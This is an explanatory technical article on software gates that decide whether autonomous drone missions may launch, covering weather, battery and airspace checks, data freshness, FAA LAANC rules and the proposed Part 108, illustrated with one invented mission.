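# Rule-based authorisation of autonomous missions: go, blocked and human review

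## What a mission authorisation gate decides

An authorisation gate is a software step that decides whether a drone or other autonomous vehicle may start a mission. Its inputs are the planned mission and current facts about the vehicle and its surroundings, such as the battery charge, the wind forecast and the airspace along the route. It returns one of three results: *go* means the mission may start, *blocked* means it may not, and *human review* means it must wait for a person's decision.

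Each condition check in the gate tests one safety condition, such as whether the wind is low enough or the battery is full enough, and gives a verdict. A fixed procedure, called the combining rule, then turns the verdicts into one result. People write the checks and the combining rule beforehand, so the same inputs under the same rules always produce the same result.

Pilots were judging whether a flight should go ahead before software gates existed. Under section 107.49 of the US *Code of Federal Regulations*, the remote pilot of a small drone must assess the local weather and airspace, any flight restrictions, and the people, property and other hazards on the ground before flight. The pilot must also make sure that the control links work and that the drone has enough power. A gate checks much the same things, but this section of the regulation gives no wind speed or battery percentage because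 it leaves the standard to the pilot. A program cannot apply an instruction as general as "assess the weather", so somebody has to choose numerical limits.

Some of those numbers are hard limits, thresholds whose breach blocks the mission and which a reviewer may not waive. The lightning rules for rocket launches are a well-known case. Near a threshold the designer may also set a review band, a range of values that sends the case to a person. In an invented example, a gate blocks any launch with a battery colder than 5 °C and sends any battery between 5 and 10 °C to a reviewer. At 4 °C nobody can approve the flight, however urgent. At 7 °C a reviewer may approve it, perhaps knowing that the battery is new and the trip short. At 15 °C the check passes without review. The band exists because a battery at 5.1 °C is hardly safer than one at 4.9 °C, and the thermometer's error may be larger than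 that difference.

A gate also needs a rule for when data or a component is missing or broken. A fail-closed gate withholds approval in these cases, either by blocking the mission or by sending it to a person. This is easy to get wrong. For example, a programmer might write the wind check as "block if the gust is above the limit". If the weather feed fails, the gust value may be replaced by the standard placeholder for an invalid number. In most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than comparison with that placeholder is false, so the check doesn't block the mission and the drone launches without weather data. Writing the check as "pass only if the gust is at or below the limit" would stop the launch, because that comparison would also be false.

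### False go and false block

The gate can make two errors. It can approve a mission that was unsafe to start, which is a false go, or refuse one that was safe to start, which is a false block. Both depend only on whether the mission was safe at the moment of starting. Approving a drone to take off in gusts above its limit is a false go even if the drone lands undamaged, and a bird strike after takeoff in good conditions does not make the approval a false go.

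A false block can endanger people, as a false go can, although blocking a mission is often the cautious choice. The risk depends on what happens when the drone does not fly. *Beyond Line of Sight*, by Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how responders used drones to locate survivors and find passable roads in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene in 2024. Such work used to need ground crews or costly crewed aircraft. A false block in such an emergency leaves someone waiting for help, or puts a helicopter crew at risk in the drone's place.

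The two errors also occur in very different numbers, because most requested missions are presumably safe. If 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and a gate without human review errs on 5% of each kind (again, invented figures), it approves 1 unsafe mission and refuses 68 missions, 49 of which are safe. Staff will see the gate refuse safe missions every week and hardly ever see it approve an unsafe one, so they will want to loosen it, even if the one false go does more harm than all the false blocks together.

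Human reviewers can also approve an unsafe mission or refuse a safe one. If a review takes too long, the effect is the same as refusing the mission.

### After planning, before launch

The gate runs after mission planning and before the vehicle moves. The plan for a drone, or unmanned aircraft system (UAS), is typically a list of waypoints, each with a position, an altitude and a time or speed (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026, *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*). Some mission software already compares the plan with a database of no-fly zones and permitted flight volumes before accepting it. If the plan breaks a constraint, the software may prompt the operator for a new plan or generate a small revision for the operator to approve.

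An authorisation gate checks the state of the world as well as the plan, because a drone with a flat battery cannot fly even a legal route. The gate does not revise plans itself but leaves that to the planner. A revised plan is treated as a new request and goes through all the checks again.

Once the drone is in the air, other functions take over. Contingency management, as Nagarajan and colleagues use the term, handles faults and surprises during flight, often through stored procedures that start when a value crosses a threshold, such as an automatic emergency landing when power runs low. In one of their scenarios, a cargo drone is flying between two regional airports when rescue helicopters arrive at a motorway accident on its route, which no check before take-off could have found. *Offshore Wind Farm Delivery with Autonomous Drones* (Schopferer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates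 planning from what it calls runtime monitoring, which detects safety-critical events during flight. In this concept, the drone works out its own take-off time from the weather, the delivery window and the availability of the wind turbine it will supply.

That offshore mission also includes a mid-air check that resembles a gate. At the edge of the wind farm, the drone asks the control room staff for permission to enter, and if the turbine is not ready it flies a holding pattern. Refusing permission there is riskier than refusing a launch, because a drone circling over the sea is using up the energy it needs to get home, whereas one in its dock can wait all day. Nagarajan and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the concept, in which the fallbacks are to return home and, as a last resort, to crash into the sea on purpose. Fail-closed is an easy rule to apply before launch because the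 vehicle is already somewhere safe, but it has no simple equivalent once the drone is in the air.

The case against fixed rules is weaker for a gate that decides before launch than for a drone in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a system which reacts by simple, rigid rules may save the aircraft without completing the mission, and they want drones to weigh goals and replan on board. Part of their case is that in flight the radio link may fail and there may be no time to consult anyone. Before launch, there is usually both a link and some time.

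### No pilot beside the drone

When a small drone is flown by hand, the person who makes the pre-flight judgement stands next to it and can feel the wind. This is becoming less common. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Drone Deliveries Expected to Increase Substantially As Concerns About Safety Remain* (2026) that delivery drones often fly where their operators cannot see them. A docked drone is kept in a weatherproof box that charges it and opens for take-off, and there may be nobody within miles.

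Cost is also a reason to automate these checks. Schopferer and colleagues write that without full autonomy, each drone would need constant and therefore costly human supervision. Nagarajan and colleagues expect that one remote pilot will more likely be responsible for many drones than for one, and they doubt that an operator will always have an accurate picture of each drone's surroundings or the time to compare all the options. A person who has to clear thirty launches in an hour must either treat the checks as a formality or leave most of them to software.

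A gate receives wind, battery charge and airspace data as numbers, but it often has no such data on "the location of persons and property on the surface", which the current US rule also requires the pilot to assess. A pilot on site can see a crane that went up yesterday or children playing by the landing pad. The gate can account for them only if a camera, a database or a person supplies the information. Fencing off the launch site helps keep children away, but it doesn't address new obstacles such as the crane.

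### The proposed US rule, Part 108

Part 108 is a proposed US rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, where nobody on the ground keeps the aircraft in view. The existing rule, Part 107, dates from 2016 and covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg), according to *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) explains that to fly out of sight, an operator needs a waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

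The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration published the proposal on 7 August 2025. It drew about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way. The FAA reopened that question for 14 days in January 2026 through *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). The final rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The requirements below are therefore proposals, and the final text may differ.

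Most of the approvals in the proposal concern the operator and the place. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a permit for lower-risk beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) operations with limited fleets. Heavier, faster or larger operations would need a certificate, which involves a closer review and a formal safety management system. Every operator would also need approval for the area where it intends to fly, including the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily operations and the take-off and landing sites. CSIS explains that an operator with these approvals could fly without seeking FAA approval for each flight.

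None of this determines whether a particular drone should take off this afternoon. A permit issued in March can't account for the wind on a day in November. Even an approval for a single flight, such as those that the US system LAANC issues automatically for controlled airspace, covers only the airspace, so the operator must still check the battery. A gate may well check that the operator's permit and area approval are in force, but the gate and these approvals can't replace each other. If anything, the proposal makes the operator's decision before each flight more important, because the regulator would no longer review each mission.

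The fact sheet lists what operators would have to check for that decision but, much like the current rule, gives no thresholds. Operators would have to know the airspace and flight restrictions along the intended route, review the official notices to pilots about temporary hazards and closures, and identify and mitigate any hazards. The fact sheet contains no requirement for software that returns go, blocked or human review. A small operator could presumably do all this with a person and a checklist, and the pressure to automate comes from the number of flights. Manufacturers would supply some of the thresholds, because they would have to develop operational limitations for their aircraft.

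The proposal would let companies called automated data service providers supply the information used to keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft. An operator could act as its own provider. Under a companion rule, Part 146, a provider would need FAA certification and a separate authorisation for each service, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. One such service, strategic deconfliction, compares planned routes before launch so that they do not cross at the same time, and a gate can use the result. Another, conformance monitoring, compares a drone's actual path with its plan during flight.

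CSIS quotes the FAA's reasoning that flight beyond visual line of sight is "predicated on the fidelity and assurance of the data". A mission authorisation gate depends on its data in the same way. Failing closed protects against a feed that has gone silent, but not against one that delivers a wrong value on time and in the right format, which is a good argument for certifying the data supplier.

Certified data can still measure the wrong thing. CSIS criticises the proposal for making the duty to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position depend largely on the density of the population below. Population density is useful for estimating how much harm a falling drone would do, but much less useful for estimating how likely the drone is to meet a low-flying aeroplane over farmland. A condition check based on it would give a clear result for the risk to people on the ground, but not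 for the risk of a mid-air collision.

People also disagree about how much a person would still do. Under the proposal, flight coordinators would oversee flights and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot certificate. According to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the person supervising would have "very little to no involvement". DLA Piper (2025) summarises objections from commenters that coordinators would only give high-level commands through automated systems, which removes human intervention as a backstop. This complaint is about control in flight, but it also applies to the gate, because the person who receives a human-review case may have no pilot's training and no view of the drone, and will know little about the conditions beyond what appears on the screen.

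### An example mission

One invented mission serves as an example throughout. A docked drone is to fly a round trip of 12 km at a speed of 10 m/s and a height of 180 ft (about 55 m). At the moment of the request, the gate has these inputs:

| Input | Value | Limit supplied with it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 78% | none |
| Forecast gusts | 9 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Planned height | 180 ft | 200 ft airspace ceiling |
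| Age of the list of temporary flight restrictions | 22 minutes | none |

Two of the four rows, the charge and the age of the list, have no limit. The gate cannot give a verdict on either until somebody decides how much energy the drone must have left when it lands and how old the list may be.

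## How weather, power and airspace are checked

The gate checks each condition by comparing a value with a threshold and turning the result into a verdict. On the example mission, forecast gusts are 9 m/s and the limit is 12 m/s, so the wind check passes. The comparison is simple, but it is harder to know where the threshold came from and whether the value will match the actual wind, battery state or airspace during the flight.

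### Wind, rain and temperature

Weather thresholds usually come from the manufacturer's manual. Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Weather constraints on global drone flyability*, looked up the limits of the drones that US commercial operators most often register. Of 33 models, only 24 had usable figures for temperature, wind and rain. Some manuals warned against strong winds but gave no speed. The researchers found no sign of test protocols or certification standards behind the figures, in the manuals or in drone regulations, so a gate that copies its wind limit from a manual is using a figure of unknown quality.

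It is also unclear whether a manufacturer's wind limit refers to the mean wind, which is an average over several minutes, or to gusts, which are peaks of a few seconds. Gao and colleagues call this an open question. Suppose the limit is 12 m/s and the mean wind is 9 m/s with gusts of 14 m/s. A gate that compares the mean with the limit lets the drone go, which is a false go if the manufacturer meant gusts. Comparing gusts with the limit, as in the example, can at worst produce a false block, so it is the safer reading until the manufacturer explains the figure.

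A 20-minute mission needs both observed and forecast weather values. The forecast covers the time and area of the flight, including the wind at minute 15, but it can be wrong. An observation can show that the forecast is already wrong, although it measures only recent conditions at the instrument's location. A cautious check compares each value with the limit and passes only if both are within it.

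Perhaps neither value describes the route very well. The nearest official station may be at an airport 20 km away, with its instruments close to the ground, while the drone flies at 55 m, where the wind is usually stronger. The weather data in the flyability study are averages over cells about 27 km wide, and Gao and colleagues list conditions that such data miss, including gusts, local showers, fog, icing and winds caused by hills or temperature differences. A weather station on the dock helps with conditions at the dock, but the example drone flies 6 km away before turning round.

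Separate checks can miss some hazards. In freezing drizzle, a drone rated for −20 °C and heavy rain passes both its temperature and rain checks, although ice can bring it down. Most manuals do not mention icing, so a designer who writes checks from the manual will probably not include one for it.

### Weather limits and flyable hours

Gao and colleagues also measured how much flying time the limits leave. They took hourly global weather data from 2008 to 2017 and counted an hour as flyable if temperature, wind and rain were all within the drone's limits. In effect, this is a weather check without a human-review band. They compared a "common" drone, which has the median limits of the 24 models, with a weather-resistant one, which has the limits of a delivery drone made by Zipline.

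| | Common drone | Weather-resistant drone |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature limits | 0 to 40 °C | −20 to 46 °C |
| Wind limit | 10 m/s | 14 m/s |
| Rain limit | no rain | 50 mm/h |
| Flyable hours per day, global median | 5.7 | 20.4 |
| The same, daylight only | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| Share of all hours flyable, median of the 100 largest cities | 64.3% | 99.5% |

The global medians cover the whole map, including stormy oceans where few people want to fly a small drone, so the city figures are more useful to most operators. The common drone could fly 94.8% of the time in Alexandria but 29.8% in Singapore. The share also varies by season, and at 60° north, the latitude of Oslo, it was more than 80% in summer and about 10% in winter.

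Rain costs the common drone far more time than wind does. Over land, rain alone rules out a median of 30.2% of hours and wind alone 7.1%. This is partly because the limit is zero, so that even a light drizzle counts. Gao and colleagues calculate that a common drone able to stand 1 mm of rain an hour and winds of 15 m/s could fly 87% of the time in the large cities, up from 41%. (The 41% does not match the 64.3% that they report elsewhere for the same drone and cities, and they do not explain the difference.)

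The extra hours come from building a tougher drone, so they don't justify looser limits for existing drones. An operator who raises the gate's limit from 10 to 15 without changing the drone also gets the extra hours, but some of them will be false gos. On the other hand, a manufacturer that sets a low limit to be safe may be preventing thousands of safe flights. Without standard tests, nobody can say how many of the blocked hours are false blocks.

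### Using the forecast's uncertainty

Comparing a forecast with a limit treats the forecast as a fact. Lombardi, Sladek and colleagues, in *No more flying blind*, a 2025 paper from Sapienza University of Rome and the University of Defence in Brno, instead estimate how likely the actual wind is to stay within a given drone's limit. Their method is for drones that take off vertically, and it has four phases:

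1. More than two weeks before the mission, the operator has only statistics from past years.
2. From two weeks to 24 hours before, a global weather model supplies forecasts.
3. From 24 hours to two hours before, a local model adds detail.
4. In the last two hours, the operator can use short-range forecasts that rely heavily on current measurements.

The operator follows the same steps in each phase. The first is to rule out drones that cannot reach the planned altitude. The operator then checks how well the weather source has predicted winds relative to the drone's limit and, under a fail-closed rule, stops if the record is too poor. The next step is to estimate the probability that the wind will stay within the limit. For the later phases, machine-learning models estimate this probability from archived forecasts and the weather that followed. The last step is to estimate the energy the flight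 will need in that wind. An overall index then combines the three figures and ranks the drones.

The paper works through one case, a 4 km photographic survey planned for 16:00 on a January day, with five drones to choose from. The estimated probability that the wind would stay within each drone's limit changed as follows:

| Drone's wind limit | 7 days before | 3 days before | 24 hours before | Local model, day of mission | Last two hours |
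|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (two drones) | 100% | 83% | 26% | 37% | 1% |
| 12.3 m/s | 100% | 83% | 37% | 52% | 5% |
| 14 m/s | 100% | 96% | 60% | 68% | 3% |
| 15.5 m/s | 100% | 100% | 77% | 75% | 6% |

On the day of the mission, the local model forecast a wind of 8.3 m/s. Simply comparing that forecast with each drone's wind limit would have passed all five drones, but the wind reached 23 m/s, far above every limit. The probability estimate did better, giving the two weakest drones only a 37% chance because the forecast wind was rising. A gate could turn such a probability into a verdict, for instance with go at 95% or more, blocked below 50% and human review in between. With those invented cut-offs, the local model's figures would have blocked two drones and sent three to a reviewer. The final update would have blocked all five, but a gate that ran only in the morning would have missed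 it.

The overall index, by contrast, would not have stopped the flight. In the last phase it still ranked the 12.3 m/s drone first, with a 5% chance of acceptable wind. Lombardi and colleagues deliberately set no cut-off in this example, and note that a cut-off could have ended the mission a day earlier. A ranking is useful for choosing a drone, but a gate must also be able to reject every drone, including the one ranked first.

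The reliability score may also be misleading. The local model scored 98.5% for the two weakest drones but failed to predict the storm. In the paper's formula, the score is the share of past cases in which both the forecast and the actual wind were within the limit. At this site the January afternoon wind stays below 10 m/s about 99% of the time, so a forecast that never predicted strong wind would score about as well. For a gate, the useful measure is how accurate the source was on the few days when the wind was near or above the limit.

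One worked case cannot show how often the method would be right, and the researchers say they have not tested it in real operations. The estimates are also rough. For the last two hours, they put the chance at 5% for the drone with the 12.3 m/s wind limit and 3% for the drone with the 14 m/s limit. The first drone cannot have had the better chance, because any wind below 12.3 m/s is also below 14 m/s. Even so, the case is a good argument for checking again shortly before launch.

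### Battery charge and the energy calculation

The simplest power check compares the battery with a fixed minimum. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot program for drones and other vehicles, can refuse to arm the motors if the battery's voltage or remaining capacity is too low. The minimum ignores the route, so it is the same for a 1 km flight as for a 12 km one. ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks* suggests either replacing a battery that fails or adjusting the minimum, and an operator in a hurry may well adjust the minimum. ArduPilot also lets an outside system refuse to let the drone arm, so a gate that has the flight plan can check whether the battery has enough charge for the route.

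That calculation estimates how much charge the mission needs:

required charge = flight time × consumption × wind allowance + reserve

In the example, the drone flies 12 km at 10 m/s, which takes 20 minutes. Suppose it uses 2.2% of its battery a minute in calm air, or 44% for the flight. A wind allowance of 25% raises this to 55%, and a reserve of 20 percentage points brings the requirement to 75%. The battery is at 78%, so the mission would pass a plain comparison.

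But the 78% charge is an estimate. If it can be wrong by 4 points either way, the true charge is between 74% and 82%. The required 75% falls within that range, so the mission goes to human review. An estimate of 79% or more would pass the check, because the true charge would be at least 75% even if the estimate were 4 points too high. An estimate below 71% would block the mission, because the true charge would be under 75% even if the estimate were 4 points too low. Any other estimate goes to human review.

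Little is at stake in this review. If the charge is really 74% and the flight uses the full 55%, the drone lands with 19% instead of 20%. A reviewer could reasonably accept that, but since the drone is on a charger, it would be even easier to wait a few minutes and resubmit the request.

The size of the reserve depends on what the vehicle may have to do after something goes wrong. *Verification of Prognostic Algorithms to Predict Remaining Flying Time*, by Hogge, Bole and colleagues, describes a limit of 30% for a large electric model aeroplane at NASA's Langley Research Center. The pilot had to begin landing by that point, with enough energy left to abandon two approaches and try again. The operators first set the figure by judgement, and the team confirmed it with ground tests after a landing overran. A drone that lands vertically at its own dock needs a different calculation, perhaps one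 that allows for hovering while someone clears the pad or for flying to another landing site.

### Wind allowance

The 25% wind allowance is a guess about the wind, and it can be checked against a formula. Lombardi and colleagues estimate the energy for a leg of a flight as the calm-air energy multiplied by

1 / (1 − φ), where φ = headwind ÷ airspeed.

A tailwind makes φ negative and the energy smaller. It is tempting to think that the two cancel on a round trip, but they do not, because the drone spends longer flying against the wind than with it. If the wind blows straight along the route, the average over both legs is 1 / (1 − φ²). For a drone with an airspeed of 10 m/s, the results are:

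| Mean wind along the route | Extra energy, round trip | Required charge in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0% | 64% |
| 3 m/s | 10% | 68% |
| 4.5 m/s | 25% | 75% |
| 6 m/s | 56% | 89% |

The 25% allowance therefore holds for a mean wind of up to about 4.5 m/s along the route. The example's forecast gives gusts of 9 m/s but no mean. If the mean were 6 m/s, the mission would need 89% and the gate should block it, even though the weather check had passed. The manual's wind limit concerns control of the drone, and a wind well below that limit can still use too much battery. A better gate would calculate the allowance each time from the forecast mean wind and its direction.

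Using a drone's maximum speed as the airspeed in the formula seems to make the energy estimate less cautious in a headwind, although Lombardi and colleagues do this and describe it as cautious. A higher airspeed lowers φ and therefore the estimated energy, but the formula doesn't include the extra drag of flying faster. A gate should use the speed at which the drone will actually fly.

### Errors in battery estimates

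The software infers a battery's remaining charge from voltage and current because, unlike a fuel tank, a battery has no liquid level to measure. These estimates contain errors because the voltage sags under load and lags behind the battery's true state, and because the battery's capacity shrinks with age. NASA researchers have tested how large the errors are.

In ground tests in 2014 and 2015, Hogge and colleagues strapped the Langley aeroplane down in a test chamber and ran its propeller at the power levels a flight would demand until the display showed 28% charge in the weakest battery, just below the 30% limit. An alarm was meant to sound two to three minutes before the limit. The team wanted the alarm to be late in at most 10% of runs and early in at most 10%. They also wanted the final charge estimate to be within 5% of the true value in at least 90% of cases.

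Of the 144 charge estimates (four batteries in each of 36 runs), 140 were within 5%, which easily met the target. The alarm was late once and early 13 times, so it missed the target for early alarms. In a gate, a late alarm corresponds to a false go and an early one to a false block, and the team had tuned the system to prefer false blocks. These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the researchers corrected the battery settings after the runs and recalculated. Before the correction, more of the charge estimates were outside the tolerance.

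Battery ageing was the main problem. After a year's gap, the old settings overestimated the batteries' capacity, and the alarm times varied more. The team then required a new capacity measurement after every 10 recharges. The manufacturer of the NASA batteries considers them worn out when they have lost 20% of their capacity. Suppose the example's 2.2% a minute came from a new battery, and the drone now carries a worn-out one. Each minute then uses 2.75% of the battery's reduced capacity, and the required charge rises from 75% to 89%. At a reading of 80%, a gate that skipped the new measurement and kept the old figure would approve the flight, and the drone would land with about 11% instead of the intended 20%.

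Errors were larger in free flight. Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) flew two eight-rotor drones with two battery models running on board (*Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters*). They compared the estimated energy at landing with a value derived from the battery's resting voltage 20 minutes later, and put the accuracy at ±10 to ±15%. In a set of 16 flights that included deep discharges, each model was off by more than 30% at least once. Errors grew when a flight ran the battery past roughly 90% depletion, where the voltage starts to fall steeply. The models also tended to overestimate the voltage when the air was below 70 °F (21 °C), because the team had calibrated them at room temperature.

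If the error were 10 points instead of 4, the check would pass only at 85% or more and block only below 65%, so a reviewer would see every request in between. With an error of 15 points, the mission would need a reading of 90% to pass. A rested battery in a dock is probably easier to read than one that has just been powering eight motors, so 4 points may be realistic for the charge before take-off. But the gate also has to predict consumption, which adds another error. For the Langley aeroplane, most of the variation between flights seemed to fall within 30% of the average power.

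The octocopter results suggest two easy precautions. An operator can calibrate the battery model at the temperatures in which the drone will fly, and set the reserve high enough to keep the battery out of the steep part of its curve. A higher reserve also makes the estimates more accurate, but it shortens flights.

### Airspace ceilings

For airspace, the gate can rely on an official decision. In the United States, a drone needs the FAA's permission to enter the controlled airspace around many airports. Operators can request it through LAANC, an automated system, using apps run by private companies called UAS service suppliers (USS). The FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) USS Performance Rules* (2025) sets out what these companies must check.

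The main input is a facility map, which divides the area around an airport into grid cells. Each cell has a ceiling, the altitude up to which the airport's air traffic staff have agreed to automatic approval. The supplier's software works out whether the flight enters controlled airspace, whether that airspace is active at the time, and which airport is responsible. It then compares the planned maximum altitude with the map. If the whole flight is at or below the ceiling, LAANC can approve it automatically. The example drone qualifies because it plans to fly at 180 ft under a ceiling of 200 ft. A flight at 250 ft would need further coordination, which is manual. LAANC does not accept requests to fly above 400 ft.

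Two details in the rules are good models for any gate. First, some airports have part-time control towers, and their airspace is uncontrolled when the tower is closed. If the software finds no schedule for an airspace, it must assume that the airspace is always active. Second, an automatic approval is not complete until the FAA's system has sent a confirmation, so a flight is not approved if the connection is lost before then.

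The comparison can still give the wrong result. The example route runs 6 km each way and may cross several cells. If one of them had a ceiling of 100 ft, the flight would not qualify as planned, and the operator would have to fly lower or split the request into parts with different altitudes. The ceiling is also measured from the ground below the drone, whereas many drones measure their height from the take-off point. If the ground along the route drops 50 ft below the dock, a drone flying 180 ft above the dock is 230 ft above the ground and over the ceiling. A gate needs terrain data to detect this.

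Weather can also invalidate an airspace approval. In Class E surface areas, the controlled airspace that reaches the ground around some smaller airports, a LAANC approval is not valid when the cloud base is below 1,000 ft, because crewed aircraft may be flying low to stay under the cloud. The FAA points out that nobody can know this before the flight. The operator is responsible for checking, so in these areas the gate must compare the cloud base with the 1,000 ft minimum. The FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization Notification Capability* explains that air traffic staff can also rescind an approval, so the gate should confirm that it is still in force.

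### Operations that LAANC blocks and operations that it only warns about

Besides altitude, suppliers must check a list of other restrictions. They must block the request for some of these, but for others they need only advise the operator by showing a warning or a link.

| Planned operation | Supplier's duty |
|---|---|
| Above 400 ft | Block |
| In a national security drone restriction, or in the flight-restricted zone around Washington, D.C. | Block |
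| In a prohibited area or an active restricted area | Block |
| In a temporary flight restriction | Advise |
| Within 3 nautical miles of a stadium during a restricted event | Advise |
| In other special-use airspace, such as a military operations area | Advise |
| At night or in twilight | Advise |
| Between 15 and 30 miles from Washington | Advise |

Some of the warnings make sense because the flight may be legal. A commercial drone may fly at night if it has suitable lights and its operator has had the required training, and the supplier may not know about either. Temporary flight restrictions are different because they close or limit airspace, for example around a wildfire or a presidential visit, and a drone that enters one may meet a firefighting aircraft. Suppliers must show these restrictions on a map, though they may leave out those that begin above 400 ft. They may, but need not,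 block requests that conflict with a restriction, so one company's app could refuse a request that another's would approve.

A LAANC approval does not prove that the airspace is clear. The FAA requires suppliers to tell users that they cannot guarantee complete or accurate data on temporary restrictions, and that pilots must check the official list before launch. This works when a pilot is holding the controller, but with a docked drone there may be nobody to read the warning. If the software checks only for LAANC approval, it will launch the drone without checking the official list.

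A gate for unattended launches therefore needs a rule that turns each kind of advice into a verdict. For a night flight, it can check whether the drone has the required lights and the operator has the required training. For a military operations area, human review seems reasonable. For a temporary restriction, the gate should compare the mission's route, altitude and flight time with the official list and block the mission if it overlaps a restriction, unless the operator has specific permission. Overtime and weather delays can change when a stadium restriction ends, so the gate should wait for the FAA's stadium data to give the actual end time after the event and not rely on the printed schedule.

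In the example, the altitude passes and the route does not cross any restriction on the gate's list. But the list is 22 minutes old, so it would not include a restriction that began 10 minutes ago.

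## How old the data may be and how long an approval lasts

A gate that checked only the contents of that list would still pass the route. The gate therefore needs a separate condition check on age, which passes only if the data is no older than a fixed limit, the check's maximum data age. Old data is easy to overlook because it still looks valid. A wind reading of 6 m/s from this morning has the same format as one from a minute ago and passes the same wind check, even if a storm has arrived since.

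### Observation, publication and download

Suppose a weather station measures the wind at 13:40 and the gate downloads the reading at 14:00. At 14:05 the download is five minutes old, but the measurement is 25 minutes old. If the limit is 15 minutes, the reading passes when the gate counts from the download but fails when it counts from the measurement. For wind, the gate should count from the measurement, because the wind may have changed at any time since then.

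Measuring the data's age from the download time is especially risky when a sensor breaks and the feed keeps repeating its last reading, because each download then seems new. MAVLink, a message format for communicating with drones, has a flag for a similar fault in radio control. The flag marks data as possibly out of date when the receiver cannot validate the incoming signal and resends the last valid data. Without such a flag, the gate can detect the fault only from the measurement time.

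Official lists need a different rule, based on when the software last confirmed that its copy matches the official one. A flight restriction published last week may still be in force, so its publication date is little help in judging whether the gate's copy is current. The FAA lets LAANC suppliers check this without downloading a whole dataset each time. The supplier's software compares the date of the dataset's last edit with the date on its own copy. If the two match, the copy is still current, even if it was downloaded days earlier.

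The gate should check when a forecast was issued and what period it covers. The period must extend to the planned landing, and there must be no newer forecast. In the case Lombardi and colleagues worked through, the local model's forecast of 8.3 m/s covered the right afternoon, but later data indicated a storm.

Timestamp errors can defeat all of these checks. If a wrong clock makes a file seem to come from 30 minutes in the future, its calculated age is −30 minutes, which is below any limit. The check should require an age between zero and the limit, allowing for clocks that disagree by a few seconds. Confusing time zones can easily cause the same error, and the FAA requires the start and end times on a LAANC approval to include the time zone or use UTC.

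A recent download can also be incomplete. If the connection drops partway through, the gate may hold a partial list with a new timestamp, and the missing records may include a restriction that applies to the mission. The FAA suggests querying the source for the total number of records in the dataset and comparing it with the number received.

### LAANC's refresh times

Version 9.0 of the FAA's rules for LAANC suppliers, published in April 2025, added a maximum time between refreshes for each dataset:

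| Data | Maximum time between refreshes |
|---|---|
| Facility maps, which hold the ceilings for automatic approval | 24 hours |
| Controlled airspace boundaries and schedules | 24 hours |
| National security drone restrictions | 24 hours |
| Special-use airspace, such as military areas | 24 hours |
| Temporary flight restrictions | 15 minutes |
| Stadium events | 5 minutes |

These figures broadly follow how fast the data changes, though the rules do not explain how the FAA chose them. Values on a facility map may change from one day to the next. Temporary restrictions can appear at short notice, and the FAA requires providers of B4UFLY, its free airspace information service, to warn users that they may get no advance information about them. Stadium restrictions change fastest because they end when the event does.

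An operator can estimate a suitable limit for other data in the same way. If changes come at random, the chance that the gate has missed one is roughly

age of the data ÷ average time between changes,

as long as the age is much the smaller of the two. Suppose that a new restriction affects the example route once every 100 days on average. With a list that is 15 minutes old, the chance of missing one is about 1 in 9,600. With a list that is 24 hours old, it is 1 in 100. An operator who will accept 1 in 10,000 can turn the formula round and multiply 100 days by 1/10,000, which gives a maximum age of about 14 minutes.

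The formula leaves out how much harm a missed change would do and whether anything else would catch it. In LAANC, a second check can catch an out-of-date facility map. Each submission includes the identifiers of the map cells that the flight touches and the dates they were last edited, and the FAA warns suppliers that mismatched data can lead to rejection. LAANC has no such check for temporary restrictions, which suppliers need only display, so there is more reason to keep that list up to date.

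These limits also apply only to the supplier's copy at the time of the check. If the list is 15 minutes old at the check, the drone launches five minutes later and the flight lasts 20 minutes, the list is 40 minutes old when the drone lands. If an operator copies the list from a supplier's app instead of the official source, the ages of the two copies add up. With a 15-minute limit on each, the list could be 30 minutes old before the gate uses it. LAANC suppliers may not use an intermediary for this data, and a careful operator would follow the same rule.

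### When data is missing

The gate can sometimes replace missing data with a cautious assumption. LAANC, for example, treats the airspace around a part-time control tower with no published schedule as always active. At worst, an operator asks for permission the flight did not need or waits for a tower that is closed.

LAANC allows a similar shortcut for restricted areas, which are closed to drones only when they are active. A supplier that doesn't want to process the active times may block flights in these areas around the clock. This causes more false blocks, because the supplier also refuses flights while the area is inactive, but it cannot produce a false go.

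LAANC also requires the supplier to cancel a request for further coordination automatically if air traffic staff have not answered it by three hours before the planned start, so a missing answer never counts as approval.

Other data has no safe substitute. Any assumed wind speed low enough to pass the check would be a guess. For temporary restrictions, an empty list is the easiest assumption to make by accident and the most dangerous, because a working source also returns an empty list when there are no restrictions. A program that starts with an empty list and carries on if the download fails will approve every route. It needs to store "no restrictions" and "no answer" as different values. When there is no answer, the check should return *unknown* rather than pass or fail, and the combining rule must define how an unknown verdict affects the overall result.

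Whether missing data matters also depends on the mission. PX4, another open-source autopilot program, by default lets a drone start its motors without knowing its position if the selected flight mode does not need one, according to PX4's *QGroundControl Flight-Readiness Status*. That is reasonable for someone flying by hand in a field, but the example drone has to follow a route out of sight, so a missing position should always prevent its launch.

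According to the same PX4 page, the operator's screen can show "Ready to Fly" on an amber background, which means that the drone can fly in its current mode but a failed check will stop it from switching to some other mode. An unattended drone might need that other mode in an emergency, so a gate for such drones should probably accept only a green background, which means that the drone is ready in every mode.

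### Refreshing the 22-minute-old list

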